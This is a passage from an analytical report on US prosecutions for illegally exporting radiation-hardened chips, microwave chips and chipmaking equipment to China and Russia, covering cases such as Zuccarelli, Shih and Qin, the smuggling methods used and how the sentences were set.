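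On 3 December 2010 Yang met the agents to collect a first purchase of five chips, priced at $80,000. His Chinese contacts had not sent the money, so he had wired some of it himself and brought $20,000 in cash withdrawn from five banks. The agents arrested him within minutes. He had a ticket to Beijing for the next day. The case ended without a jury trial.

Yang pleaded guilty in March 2011 to conspiring to violate the Arms Export Control Act. A judge sentenced him to 18 months that October (Sundar, 2011, *Wash. Man Gets 18 Months For Satellite Smuggling Plan*). He served nearly 11 months in prison and another four under house arrest. Yang told Lague and colleagues that what he had done was wrong but that the government had "grossly exaggerated" it.

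### Philip He's chips in baby formula containers

Philip Chaohui He worked as an engineer for California's transportation agency and was the only employee of a side business, Sierra Electronic Instruments. The business had estimated sales of $110,000 in 2010, according to Export Law Blog's *The Third Deadly Sin* (2012). In May 2011 it ordered 312 radiation-hardened memory chips for $549,654 from Aeroflex, a manufacturer in Colorado Springs. An accomplice had already arranged two transfers totalling about $489,720 to Philip He's bank account.

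Aeroflex's salespeople had never heard of Philip He's company, and its payment made them more suspicious. Customers usually paid a deposit, but Philip He sent a certified cheque for the full amount within days, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Export Law Blog's *California Man Sentenced to Three Years for Export Violations* (2014). Aeroflex alerted Homeland Security agents. Philip He then signed a certificate stating that the chips were for use only in the United States, and undercover agents delivered the chips to his business in Oakland.

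On 11 December 2011 he drove to the port of Long Beach, where a Chinese ship was due to leave for Shanghai within days. The ship belonged to a state-owned company that was making steel towers for the San Francisco Bay Bridge, a project he worked on. He had told one of the company's employees that he wanted to return a colleague's belongings. Agents arrested him on the dock and found 200 chips in baby formula containers, inside boxes labelled "milk powder" in Chinese.

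Investigators never found the other 112 chips and believed they had reached China, according to AJOT's *Chinese technology smuggler sentenced to 3 years*. Prosecutors had alleged that Philip He and an accomplice carried an earlier batch into Mexico that summer and flew it from Mexico City to Shanghai, AmericaSpace reported. If so, more than a third of the order got through, even though the operation began with a warning from the manufacturer, because agents had delivered real chips and apparently lost track of some.

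Philip He pleaded guilty in September 2013 to conspiring to violate the Arms Export Control Act and to smuggling. In December Judge Wiley Daniel sentenced him to 36 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to ICE's *Chinese national sentenced to 3 years in federal prison* (2013). Prosecutors had asked for about a year more and the defence for a year less. The judge said Philip He had "bent over backwards to avoid getting caught" but had otherwise led a productive life and been a model prisoner. Officials believed the chips were for China's space programme, but Philip He said he had thought the customer was commercial.

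Soon afterwards, the government fined Aeroflex $8 million for export violations that the company had disclosed itself. Export Law Blog predicted that the fine would make Aeroflex less willing to report suspicious customers. The Lattice cases suggest that a fine does not always have that effect, since Lattice reported a buyer six years after paying a fine of its own.

### Counterfeits to replace stolen chips

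In the summer of 2015, Xianfeng Zuo asked Jiang Yan, who also traded electronic parts in China, to find several hardened Xilinx chips. Yan approached a person in the United States, who warned him that the chips needed an export licence. When the person objected that someone would have to steal the chips from military stock, Yan offered fakes to replace them.

A third trader, Daofu Zhang, posted eight counterfeit chips with Xilinx labels to the American contact in November. The three men then flew to the United States together to complete the purchase. On 10 December they drove to a meeting place beside a motorway in Milford, Connecticut, where federal agents arrested them.

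Yan pleaded guilty to attempted export and conspiracy to sell counterfeit goods. He was sentenced to about 12 months, which he had already served, and forfeited $63,000 in cash that agents had seized from him. Zuo and Zhang were sentenced to 15 months each, according to the Department of Justice. Prosecutors did not name the customer in China, and no genuine chips left the country.

This scheme was more brazen than Yang's or Philip He's because it involved a plan to steal from the military, yet the men received shorter sentences. This is perhaps because the theft never took place, and the only goods they delivered were fakes they had sent to the United States themselves.

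### Peter Zuccarelli's shipments for two space programmes

While Yan was trying to get Xilinx chips, Peter Zuccarelli was buying them directly from a supplier. Zuccarelli owned American Coating Technologies, in the Dallas suburb of Plano. Between June 2015 and March 2016 he spent more than $1.5 million on hardened chips for customers of the Chinese and Russian space programmes.

An accomplice, whom prosecutors identified only as "SR", ran the operation. SR, a naturalised US citizen born in Pakistan, found the customers and passed their orders to Zuccarelli. SR also arranged for $1,575,983 to reach Zuccarelli's bank account and told him how to disguise the exports, according to court records described in Snider's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Illegally Exporting Radiation-Hardened ICs*.

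Zuccarelli ordered from two companies, one in California and one in Colorado, and certified to them that his own business would use the chips. This made the purchases look domestic, as in the cases of Manten and Philip He. Zuccarelli had the advantage of running an established technical business. He also paid from an American account, so the suppliers could not see that the money came from SR's customers.

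Snider gave the model numbers of two of the chips, an Aeroflex memory chip that keeps its data when the power is off and a Xilinx FPGA designed for heavy signal processing. A satellite might use the FPGA to process images or radio signals before sending them to the ground. Snider noted that the parts could also help guide ballistic missiles, but prosecutors said the customers wanted them for use in space.

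When the chips arrived, Zuccarelli repackaged them, declared them as "touch screen parts" and shipped them abroad without a licence. A customs officer would not have been surprised to see a coatings company exporting parts for screens. Zuccarelli also created false paperwork and made false statements to hide the scheme from the government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced for Conspiring to Illegally Export Radiation Hardened Integrated Circuits*.

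The department did not explain how the investigation began. It did say that Zuccarelli also tried to export what he "believed to be" hardened chips, so investigators had probably replaced at least one order with harmless parts by then. If so, they had learned from cases like Philip He's, or at least avoided the same risk. Earlier shipments had already left the country, and the department did not report recovering any of them.

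Prosecutors charged Zuccarelli on 30 June 2017 with one count of conspiring to smuggle goods and to violate IEEPA. They used a criminal information, a charging document that does not go through a grand jury. A felony defendant must consent to being charged this way, so its use usually means the two sides have already agreed on a plea. Zuccarelli pleaded guilty five weeks later and remained free on a $10,000 bond.

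The count carried a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to Courthouse News' *Tech Smuggler to Russia & China Gets 46 Months*. In January 2018 Judge Amos Mazzant sentenced Zuccarelli to 46 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and fined him $50,000. A completed export charged under IEEPA itself could have brought up to 20 years, so the choice of charge greatly reduced the longest sentence he could receive.

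This was probably the most damaging of the six cases. Zuccarelli handled almost three times the value of Philip He's order and exported chips for months. He used false end-use statements to obtain chips from two manufacturers in a specialised market, including one whose products other smugglers had failed to obtain.

### Tao Li's arrest at Los Angeles airport

Between December 2016 and January 2018, Tao Li, who lived in China, used several false names to contact private companies and individuals in the United States. He was looking for two kinds of radiation-hardened part: power amplifiers, which strengthen electrical signals, and supervisory circuits, which monitor a computer's power supply and restart the computer if the voltage drops too low.

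He and his associates agreed to pay a "risk fee" for illegal export, and he wired money to a bank account in Arizona. In September 2018 he flew to the United States to meet one of his contacts, who was an undercover agent. Agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport on his way to Arizona.

Tao Li pleaded guilty to conspiring to export the parts without a licence, in violation of IEEPA. On 16 October 2019 Judge Diane Humetewa sentenced him to 40 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to 40 Months in Prison* (2019). Officials said the operation had kept the technology out of the wrong hands, but did not give the number or value of the parts or name their final user.

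### Undercover sellers and travelling buyers

Undercover agents took part in at least four of these six cases. Undercover work suited hardened chips because a buyer had to approach one of a few manufacturers or find someone who could. If that manufacturer or go-between contacted the authorities, agents could pose as the supplier. They could then record the buyer discussing the licence, accept a payment and choose where to hand over the goods.

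The recordings could prove that the buyer knew the export was illegal. Prosecutors had lacked such evidence in the Sun case and had needed ten years of emails to assemble it against Chitron. Proving the chip's classification also mattered less in a sting, because prosecutors could charge conspiracy.

Its weakness was that agents still had to reach the buyer. Wan Li Yuan stayed in China after trying to buy Lattice's chips, and prosecutors got only his money. Xian and Li Li went to Hungary, which cooperated with the American warrant, while Yan's group and Tao Li came to the United States. Buyers may have thought meeting in person was safer than sending a large payment to a stranger, but leaving China exposed them to arrest.

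Buyers of other spacecraft parts also risked arrest by travelling to the United States. William Ali of New Zealand travelled to Seattle in April 2016 to collect parts from an undercover agent and received two years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Zealand Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Export Sensitive Parts to China*. See Kee Chin of Hong Kong also received two years after entering the country to obtain accelerometers, which measure changes in motion, according to the department's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced to Two Years in Prison*. Agents arrested Yue Wu at San Francisco airport at the end of an unrelated visit, after he had spent more than two years trying to buy an accelerometer. He received 18 months, according to the department's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison*.

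These convictions came from a much larger number of investigations. IRE's *Investigation reveals role of amateurs in China’s military buildup* (2013) reports that the government had more than 350 active cases of military technology smuggling linked to China in 2013, over 50% more than in 2010. Of 280 arms export and embargo prosecutions that Lague and colleagues reviewed, 66 involved China, and about a third of those concerned military aerospace technology such as hardened chips. Because cases that start with a manufacturer's report or an informant catch buyers who arouse suspicion, it is hard to tell from them how many others, like Zuccarelli in his first months, placed orders that seemed normal.

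### Why the sentences ranged from 12 to 46 months

| Defendant | Parts | Value | Did they leave the US? | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Wei Xian and Li Li | Thousands of PROMs | Not announced | No | 24 months each, plus 7 already spent in custody |
| Lian Yang | 300 programmable chips | $620,000 | No | 18 months |
| Philip He | 312 memory chips | $549,654 | Officials believed 112 did | 36 months |
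| Jiang Yan | Several Xilinx chips | $63,000 in cash seized | No | About 12 months |
| Xianfeng Zuo and Daofu Zhang | Same chips as Yan | Same deal as Yan | No | 15 months each |
| Peter Zuccarelli | Memory chips and FPGAs | $1,575,983 | Yes | 46 months |
| Tao Li | Amplifiers and supervisory circuits | Not announced | No | 40 months |

All nine defendants pleaded guilty, so their pleas cannot explain the differences in their sentences. The statute cannot explain them either, because the defendants in the munitions cases received between 18 and 36 months, while Zuccarelli and Tao Li, whose chips came under the more permissive Commerce Department rules, received the longest sentences. The statutory maximum was also a poor predictor. Philip He faced up to 35 years under the original indictment but received ten months less than Zuccarelli, whose maximum was five years.

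Whether the export succeeded explains more of the difference in sentences. Zuccarelli certainly sent chips abroad and Philip He probably did, and both received longer sentences than most of the others. But Tao Li, who obtained nothing, received only six months less than Zuccarelli. The value of the goods also explains some of the difference. The longest sentence was for the largest known order, but Yang planned to spend more than Philip He and received a sentence half as long.

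The effect of a defendant's role on his sentence is harder to assess. Zuccarelli took instructions from SR, yet his sentence was the longest of the nine. Yan negotiated the Connecticut deal and proposed the fakes, but got a slightly shorter sentence than the man who asked him to find the chips. Prosecutors did not explain that difference.

Judges may have started from a similar point in most of these cases and then differed over how far below it to go. Zuccarelli's 46 months is the bottom of the guideline range for a first offender at base level 26 after the usual reduction for a guilty plea. Prosecutors sought about four years for Philip He, which is in the same range. Judge Daniel chose a lower figure, citing Philip He's earlier life and good conduct in jail. Judge Lee's allowance for the months in Hungary is the only other recorded reason that bears directly on the length of a sentence.

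Local practice may also have affected sentences. The federal court in Seattle sentenced Yang, Ali, Chin and Wu to between 18 and 24 months each for munitions offences, while Tao Li received 40 months in Arizona for a failed purchase of the same general kind. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Tao Li's sentence could have been longer partly because it came later. But since the sentencing guidelines are advisory, two judges could lawfully give very different sentences to buyers who had done nearly the same thing.

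## Yi-Chi Shih and the microwave chips sent to Chengdu

Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineering professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), worked with engineers in Chengdu, in south-western China. They designed their own chips and had an American factory make them, whereas the buyers in the satellite cases mostly wanted chips that manufacturers already sold. A jury convicted Shih on all 18 counts in June 2019. The legal dispute over two of those counts lasted another five years, and his prison sentence rose from 63 months to 85.

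### How engineers design a microwave chip

Shih's chips were monolithic microwave integrated circuits (MMICs), the kind of amplifier that Manten had sent to Xi'an.

*United States v. Haoyang Yu* (Montecalvo, 2025), an opinion about a different engineer, described how a designer creates a microwave chip. The designer first builds a model of the circuit, which may contain thousands of formulas, and tests it in thousands of computer simulations. The designer then draws a layout, a diagram that gives the exact size and position of every component. This work can take three to six months. A factory, called a foundry, then makes a prototype. Prototypes cost the company in that case $35,000 to $50,000 each, and the first was almost never good enough to sell.

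Foundries usually give customers a design kit, which contains building blocks that the customer can rearrange and software for the simulations. With a good simulation, designers can predict how a chip will perform before it is made, which became important to the legal argument. The foundry prints the finished pattern onto wafers, thin discs of semiconductor that are then divided into chips.

### An order in another man's name

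According to the Ninth Circuit, Shih and his colleagues at Chengdu RML, a Chinese company, began research in September 2012 for AVIC 607, a state-owned weapons developer. They needed a foundry, and in early 2013 Kiet Mai, who ran the Los Angeles company MicroEx Engineering, agreed to approach the American foundry Cree without mentioning Shih.

Cree asked Mai to complete an export questionnaire. Shih filled it in, and it went to Cree under Mai's name. It listed MicroEx as the customer, a frequency of up to 18 gigahertz (GHz) and a power of up to 10 watts. It also stated that export controls did not apply to the chips and that they would not go abroad.

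Two entries on the Commerce Control List covered amplifiers of this kind:

- ECCN 3A001.b.2.b applied above 6.8 GHz and up to 16 GHz, if the average output was more than 1 watt.
- ECCN 3A001.b.2.c applied above 16 GHz and up to 31.8 GHz, if the average output was more than 0.8 watts.

Both also required a "fractional bandwidth" of more than 10%. This is the width of the frequency band in which a chip works well, divided by the band's centre frequency. A chip that covers 8 to 12 GHz has a band 4 GHz wide, centred on 10 GHz, so its fractional bandwidth is 40%.

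The form listed a power of "up to" 10 watts, at least ten times the limit in either entry, which should have cast doubt on the answer about export controls. But "up to" gives only a maximum, and a customer in Los Angeles needed no licence anyway. The lie about who would use the chips mattered more than the one about their classification, as with Manten's false end-user forms.

Cree gave Mai access to a web portal with the design kit and other confidential material. Mai asked for a single username and password and emailed them to Shih, who passed them to his colleagues in China. These colleagues designed the chips, answered comments from Cree's engineers and ran simulations, while Cree believed it was dealing with MicroEx. On 26 December 2013 Cree shipped four wafers to Mai's company. Shih sent them on to China through several intermediaries in early 2014, and tests there gave results consistent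 with the simulations.

Money for the order came through Pullman Lane Productions, a Hollywood Hills company that Shih controlled, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electrical Engineer Sentenced to More Than Five Years in Prison*. One of Pullman Lane's backers was a company in Beijing. Shih was also president of Chengdu GaStone, which was building its own MMIC factory. BIS put GaStone and the Beijing company on the Entity List on the same day in August 2014.

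### Shih's defence at trial

Only two of the 18 counts directly concerned export law, one for exporting the chips without a licence and one for conspiracy. Six counts were for defrauding Cree by mail and electronic communications, one was for conspiring to get into its portal, and one was for money laundering. The remaining eight were for a false statement to the FBI, false tax returns and false statements to the tax authorities about foreign assets.

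The fraud and portal charges did not depend on whether the chips needed a licence. A Cree manager, Jeffrey Barner, testified that the company typically did not give its foundry materials to customers in China and would have cut off Mai's access if it had known he was sharing his password. Prosecutors could therefore argue that Shih had taken confidential information, which the fraud laws treat as property.

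Mai had already pleaded guilty to smuggling in December 2018, and he testified at the trial. He received 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine.

Shih's lawyers argued that the chips had never gone to China. FBI agents had found no Cree chips when they searched his house, but a defence paralegal later reported finding two boxes of them there, and Barner testified that the chips were genuine. The lawyers told the jury that the agents had missed the boxes, which cast doubt on the whole investigation. The jury still convicted Shih.

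Shih also relied on an exemption for fundamental research, whose results scientists normally publish. UCLA knew about his links with a Chinese company, and neither side disputed that he was an acclaimed researcher. But the exemption covers "technology", which the EAR define as information such as blueprints and formulas. Witnesses described practical uses for the chips, and Shih's business plans suggested that a particular customer would use them. The Ninth Circuit held that a jury could reasonably treat the chips as goods. The exemption was probably one of his weaker arguments, since a manufactured wafer is hard to describe as information.

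Prosecutors called Peter Mattis, a China specialist, to testify that AVIC 607 seemed to focus on components that might go into missiles. The appeals court thought they had probably broken the rules by not disclosing enough about his evidence before trial, but it let the convictions stand because the defence had questioned Mattis at a separate hearing and did not dispute what he said about the company.

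### Whether an untested chip can be "rated for operation"

Both control-list entries applied to chips "rated for operation" at the stated frequencies. In the Chitron case, the manufacturer's data sheet listed the converters' rating. Shih's chips were a custom order, and prosecutors had no evidence that anyone had tested them before they left the United States.

In April 2020 the trial judge, John Kronstadt, ruled that a chip is not "rated" until someone has made it, tested it and confirmed that it works within the stated limits. He noted that other entries on the list say "designed or rated". Courts usually assume that each word in a rule adds something, so "rated" ought to mean more than "designed". Testimony from electrical engineers also supported his reading. He acquitted Shih of both export counts.

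Kronstadt later restored the conspiracy conviction because Shih had agreed to export the chips without filing the electronic declaration, which the law required even if the chips needed no licence. The acquittal for the unlicensed export remained, and the government appealed.

In July 2023 the Ninth Circuit reversed it. Dictionaries, including technical ones, define a machine's rated frequency or voltage as the one at which it is designed to operate. The court accepted that this definition makes "designed or rated" repetitive, but preferred some repetition to a doubtful reading of the text.

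Its main concern was that the judge had created a "gaping loophole" that would let an exporter design a controlled chip, run reliable simulations, ship the chip freely and test it only after it arrived. This was very close to what had happened with Cree's wafers. Shih replied that the judge's reading protected prototypes and research models. The court answered that this reading would exempt every chip not tested before export, and that the EAR already had an exemption for research. It added that expert witnesses cannot decide what a legal rule means.

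The loophole argument seems right. Simulation is a normal part of designing these chips, so a buyer could easily postpone testing. It is less satisfying that a word can mean one thing to the engineers who testified and another in the law they must follow. The court answered that the wilfulness requirement protects people who misunderstand, but that was little help to Shih, who had completed a false questionnaire.

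The ruling also leaves some difficult cases open. If "rated" means "designed", a chip intended to produce 10 watts might be controlled even if it produced only half a watt. The court did not have to consider this because Shih's chips worked as planned.

After *Wu*, a jury in the First Circuit decides whether a chip fits the description on the control list. *Shih* concerned the earlier question of what the description means, which judges decide. The *Shih* court's dislike of loopholes would probably also count against the argument in the Lattice dispute that the word "ambient" removes many military-grade chips from the list.

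### How the sentence rose to 85 months

The reversal mattered because of §2M5.1, the sentencing guideline that sets the base offence level for breaches of the EAR at either 26 or 14. Level 26 applies if the offence evaded "national security controls" or controls on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or if it involved a financial transaction with a country that supports terrorism.

A judge normally takes off three levels for a defendant who pleads guilty promptly and accepts responsibility. If the offence level is below 16, the most a defendant can get is two. For a first offender with no other adjustments, the sentencing table gives these ranges:

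| Base offence level | Range after a trial | Level after a guilty plea | Range after a guilty plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 63–78 months | 23 | 46–57 months |
| 14 | 15–21 months | 12 | 10–16 months |

The starting level therefore affects the sentence far more than the plea does. Someone who starts at 26 and pleads guilty faces a minimum about three times as long as someone who starts at 14 and loses at trial. Since November 2023, many first offenders have qualified for a further two-level reduction, which would lower the range for a guilty plea at base level 26 to 37–46 months.

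The base offense level does not depend on the value or quantity of the goods, although a judge can consider the scale of the exports when choosing the sentence.

When Kronstadt first sentenced Shih in July 2021, Shih's acquittal on the unlicensed export still stood, so Kronstadt used offence level 14 for the conspiracy. The sentencing range for all the offences together was 46 to 57 months. Kronstadt went above it and imposed 63 months in prison, a $300,000 fine and $362,698 in restitution to the tax authorities.

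After the appeals court restored the conviction that had been set aside, Kronstadt had to resentence Shih. This time he used offense level 26 for the export counts, and adjustments brought the total to 30. Hurwitz (2024), in *USA v. Shih*, gave the new sentencing range as 97 to 120 months. In November 2023 Kronstadt imposed 85 months, a year below the minimum.

The bottom of the range rose by 51 months, but the sentence rose by only 22. Kronstadt had sentenced Shih above the first range and below the second, so he seems to have thought the right sentence lay between them. The guideline still had a large effect, because Shih's conduct was the same both times and only its legal classification had changed.

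### Shih's case for the lower level

Shih appealed again, arguing that his base offense level should have been 14. The guidelines do not define "national security controls", so his lawyers turned to the Export Administration Act of 1979, which distinguished controls on goods that could strengthen another country's military from controls that served foreign policy or met international obligations. The United States had added the two MMIC entries to its list to comply with the Wassenaar Arrangement, so his lawyers argued that they were foreign policy controls.

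Hurwitz, writing for the Ninth Circuit in October 2024, replied that a control can serve both purposes. The Wassenaar countries wanted to prevent destabilising build-ups of conventional weapons. More importantly, BIS had listed national security, missile technology, nuclear non-proliferation and anti-terrorism as the reasons for the controls in these entries.

Shih's lawyers also argued that level 26 was meant for exceptionally serious conduct, since the guideline groups national security controls with weapons of mass destruction and the financing of countries that support terrorism. The court had already in effect rejected this argument when it approved level 26 for unlicensed exports of thermal cameras. It also cited a 1997 First Circuit decision about computer equipment for Libya, which held that prosecutors don't have to show that the goods threatened national security. The government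 decides which exports are sensitive, and judges should not revisit that decision at sentencing.

Shih's remaining argument was that his crime was closer to a paperwork offence, for which the sentencing guidelines recommend a low offence level. This was hard to maintain because he had hidden his identity from Cree, denied that the chips would go abroad and done business with a company involved in missiles. The court affirmed his 85-month sentence.

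The ruling makes the starting level easy to predict, because a lawyer can usually find it by reading the reasons in the control-list entry. It also avoids the timing problem in *Wu*, since BIS had published these reasons before the export. But it gives the agency a lot of influence over prison sentences. A trader who sells an outdated product still listed for national security reasons starts at the same level as someone who supplies a missile developer. BIS's reasons for controlling AI accelerators could affect sentences in the same way.

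In August 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security barred Shih from US exports until November 2033. The ten-year ban runs from the second judgment, so it will end more than 14 years after the jury's verdict.

### The wafer-cutting machine for Chengdu GaStone

After BIS listed Chengdu GaStone in August 2014, the company still needed chipmaking equipment. One item it wanted was a DTX-150, made by Dynatex of Santa Rosa, California. The machine scratches lines across a wafer with a diamond, then breaks the wafer along them to separate the chips. It was classified as EAR99, so an unlisted Chinese factory could generally have bought it without a licence.

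According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Arrested in United States for Alleged Scheme*, two Chinese nationals, Han Li and Lin Chen, allegedly arranged the purchase, naming Jiangsu Hantang International, a trading company in Nanjing, as the buyer and user and telling Dynatex to keep GaStone's name out of the export information. A grand jury indicted them in December 2020, but the court unsealed the indictment only in 2024, the day after agents arrested Lin Chen in Chicago. Officials believed Li was in China.

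Prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy, smuggling, submitting false export information and violating IEEPA. In October 2024 Lin Chen pleaded guilty to one count of causing an unlawful export, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty To Illegally Exporting Semiconductor Manufacturing Machine*. He admitted knowing by 4 December 2015 that GaStone could not receive the machine without a licence. He helped arrange the sale about six days later. Judge William Alsup scheduled his sentencing for January 2025.

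Prosecutors had a simpler task than in Shih's case. They needed to show that GaStone was on the Entity List and that Lin Chen knew it, and did not have to prove anything about frequency or power. The sentencing guideline is harder to apply because an EAR99 product has no ECCN and so no listed reasons for control. Prosecutors can point out that BIS listed GaStone partly for national security reasons, but a defendant can reply that BIS also cited foreign policy and that the machine itself was not sensitive. For a first offender who pleads guilty, the guideline range could be 10 to 16 months or 46 to 57 months, depending on whether the court finds that the export evaded national security controls.

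The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought a civil case against Dynatex. In its *Proposed Charging Letter* (2021), BIS alleged that someone had warned the company before the sale that GaStone was on a blacklist and that its name should not appear on the shipping documents. Dynatex replied that it could go ahead because GaStone was its distributor's customer. Dynatex kept sending consumables and accessories to GaStone and to a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group after learning that both were on the Entity List. It said it had thought the licence requirement did not cover such items.

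The institute belonged to the same state group that had bought parts through Manten and Chitron. Rubenfeld (2021) reported in *California Firm Settles U.S. Case of Illicit Exports to Chinese Semiconductor Firm* that a unit of that group also owned a minority stake in GaStone.

Dynatex agreed to a penalty of $469,060, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Announces $469,060 Settlement Agreement with California-Based Semiconductor Company* (2021). This was twice the value of the exports ($234,530) and the legal maximum for the single charge of conspiracy. But BIS required only $50,000 immediately, about a fifth of the exports' value, and suspended the rest for a year. Rubenfeld noted that BIS would waive the suspended amount if Dynatex committed no further violations, closed down, or was bought by a US company with a compliance programme.

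### Haoyang Yu's trial in Massachusetts

Prosecutors were much less successful against Haoyang Yu, another MMIC engineer. Yu worked for Analog Devices, a Massachusetts chip company that used the Taiwanese foundry Win Semiconductor. From about mid-2016, he copied Analog Devices' design files to his own computer. He named some after Pokémon characters and disguised one as a photograph by calling it "Kids8600.jpg".

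In March 2017 Yu registered a company, Tricon, in his wife's name. He sent Win his first design two days after receiving its design kit, a step that typically takes customers several weeks to several months. He left Analog Devices that July and began selling chips that Tricon advertised as substitutes for his former employer's chips or improvements on them.

Because Win was in Taiwan, prosecutors treated the transfer of controlled designs as an illegal export of technology. They added two export counts to charges of possessing trade secrets, wire fraud and immigration offences, for a total of 21 counts. Yu objected that Analog Devices and another American company had also sent files for controlled MMICs to foreign foundries without licences, and that no one had prosecuted them. The government replied that he had no evidence those transfers were unlawful. The Intercept (2022) also reported,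 citing court documents, that the export classification was confusing and that a sting operation had failed.

The trial began in May 2022 and lasted 15 days. Judge William Young had already dismissed one count because prosecutors brought it too late, and he acquitted Yu of another himself. The jury convicted Yu of possessing one stolen trade secret, a prototype chip design, and acquitted him of the other 18 counts, including both export charges. Prosecutors then dropped the case against his wife. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lexington Man Convicted of Possessing Stolen Trade Secret* (2022) called this the first conviction at a trial of this kind in Massachusetts.

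Yu received six months in prison and a $55,000 fine. He also had to pay nearly $200,000 towards his former employer's legal costs and could not work in the microchip industry for three years after his release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Engineer Sentenced for Possessing Stolen Semiconductor Trade Secret*.

Juries do not give reasons, so it is impossible to know whether the jurors doubted the classification of Yu's designs or his knowledge of the rules. But his export case was very different from that of Shih, who had lied on an export form and had a customer that developed weapons. Yu had used the same foundry as his employer, in a friendly territory, and the government acknowledged that it had not found the economic espionage it had feared. His concealment was good evidence mainly that he was hiding the files from Analog Devices.

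On appeal, Yu argued that the prototype was not a trade secret. Analog Devices was already selling the finished chip when agents searched his house, and he said a competitor could have copied the design from it. The First Circuit disagreed in December 2025. Judge Montecalvo wrote that a jury could accept the prosecution's evidence that reverse-engineering a finished chip takes weeks of skilled work and expensive equipment.

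Yu also made the broader claim that officials had targeted him because he was ethnically Chinese. Investigators had classified his case as foreign counterintelligence and noted that he had studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Andrew Lelling, then the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts, had said of the department's campaign against Chinese technology theft that "a lot of our targets are going to be Han Chinese", because the country trying to steal the technology was, he said, almost entirely Han Chinese. Judge Young found significant evidence of implicit bias, but concluded that agents would probably have investigated anyone in Yu's position, because the chips had possible military uses.

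The First Circuit made part of this defence easier to prove. A defendant who accuses prosecutors of discrimination must still produce "clear evidence", but one who accuses investigators needs to show only that discrimination was more likely than not. Yu failed to meet even the lower standard. He identified four former Analog Devices employees, none of Chinese descent, whom the company had accused of taking similar secrets to a competitor, but he could not show that investigators had known about them and chosen to do nothing. Other defendants will probably face the same difficulty, since evidence about cases investigators decided not to pursue is mostly in the government's files.

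## Sales to blacklisted military universities: Shuren Qin and Cadence

Yi-Chi Shih's lawyers spent years arguing about whether his chips met a description on the control list. When the buyer is on the Entity List, exporters need a licence for almost any American product, so who the customer was and what the seller knew matter much more than the product's technical description. Shuren Qin, a businessman in Massachusetts, received two years in prison in 2021 for sending underwater microphones to a Chinese military university. In 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay $140.6 million over exports to another, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT).

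### Proving a case against a listed buyer's supplier

To prove an export crime, prosecutors must show that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) required a licence and that the defendant wilfully exported without one, according to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with Cadence. The need for a licence is usually easy to prove if the buyer is listed, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes each listed organisation's name and any known aliases and addresses. Prosecutors can show a jury the entry and its date instead of the technical evidence that the Chitron and Shih trials required.

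Prosecutors also don't have to show that the buyer used the goods for weapons. BIS can list an organisation if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the organisation threatens US security or foreign policy interests. This is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Once an organisation is listed, the licence requirement applies even if a particular order is for harmless research.

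It is harder to prove that the goods were connected to the listed organisation and that the seller knew this. There is little to dispute if the organisation ordered under its own name, but if it used a trader or another name, prosecutors need delivery records, emails and witnesses to show where the goods went.

### Qin's hydrophones for a university in Xi'an

Qin, a Chinese national, came to the United States on an investor visa in 2014 and lived in Wellesley, near Boston. His company, LinkOcean Technologies, imported marine instruments into China from North America and Europe. Between about July 2015 and December 2016 he arranged the export of at least 60 hydrophones to Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced for Illegal Exports to Northwestern Polytechnical University*.

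Hydrophones are underwater microphones that oceanographers use to study the sea and navies use to listen for submarines. The university worked on underwater vehicles, drones and missiles, and had been on the Entity List since 2001. Qin did not tell the American manufacturer that the university was the customer, and he caused the US government to receive false information about the end user.

In April 2021 Qin pleaded guilty to ten counts, only three of which were for the exports themselves (one of conspiracy and two of smuggling). Four were for money laundering, for four transfers totalling more than $100,000 that he had made from China to the United States to promote the scheme. Prosecutors had also charged the men who sent deposits for Lattice's chips with money laundering.

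The other three counts were for false statements to officials. In July 2016 Qin certified on an immigration form that he had never committed a crime without being arrested for it, although he had already exported hydrophones illegally. In November 2017 he told customs officers that he exported only instruments that attach to a buoy, but he had also exported robotic boats and underwater vehicles, and had sent a sonar system to a Chinese military unit. In 2018 he told investigators that none of his customers was on the Entity List, but at least two, the university in Xi'an and NUDT, were on it.

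Before sentencing, prosecutors wrote that Qin knew about the university's listing and wanted to satisfy a "VIP" customer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *1st Circuit Says CBP Had Reasonable Suspicion Chinese National Violated Export Laws*. In September 2021, Judge Denise Casper sentenced him to two years in prison, two years of supervised release and a $20,000 fine. He also faced deportation.

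Qin's two-year sentence does not settle how judges should treat exports that are illegal mainly because of the buyer. The same question arose over the machine for Chengdu GaStone. His sentence fell between the guideline ranges for the lower and higher base offence levels, but it also covered money laundering and false statements.

### The search of Qin's laptop and phone

Some of the evidence came from a search in November 2017, when Qin landed in Boston from China and customs officers questioned him and searched his laptop and iPhone without a warrant. He asked Casper to exclude what they found and what he told them.

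Casper held eight days of hearings. LinkOcean's website had named the "Chinese Navy" as a customer, and agents testified that they feared Qin was buying equipment for the navy. They had also learned that he was interested in underwater drones and sonobuoys, which are floating sensors that aircraft drop to detect submarines. Casper allowed the evidence. Qin then pleaded guilty but appealed the ruling on the search.

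The First Circuit upheld Qin's convictions on 9 January 2023. The US Constitution generally requires officers to get a warrant, based on probable cause, before searching someone's computer, but they have wider powers at the border. Judge David Barron wrote that the agents had reasonable suspicion, a lower standard, that Qin was exporting controlled marine instruments without licences. The agents had evidence that some of his clients were restricted organisations, that he wanted to ship goods requiring licences, and that he was willing to hide his activities. The court also ruled that neither the length nor the scope of the search made a warrant necessary.

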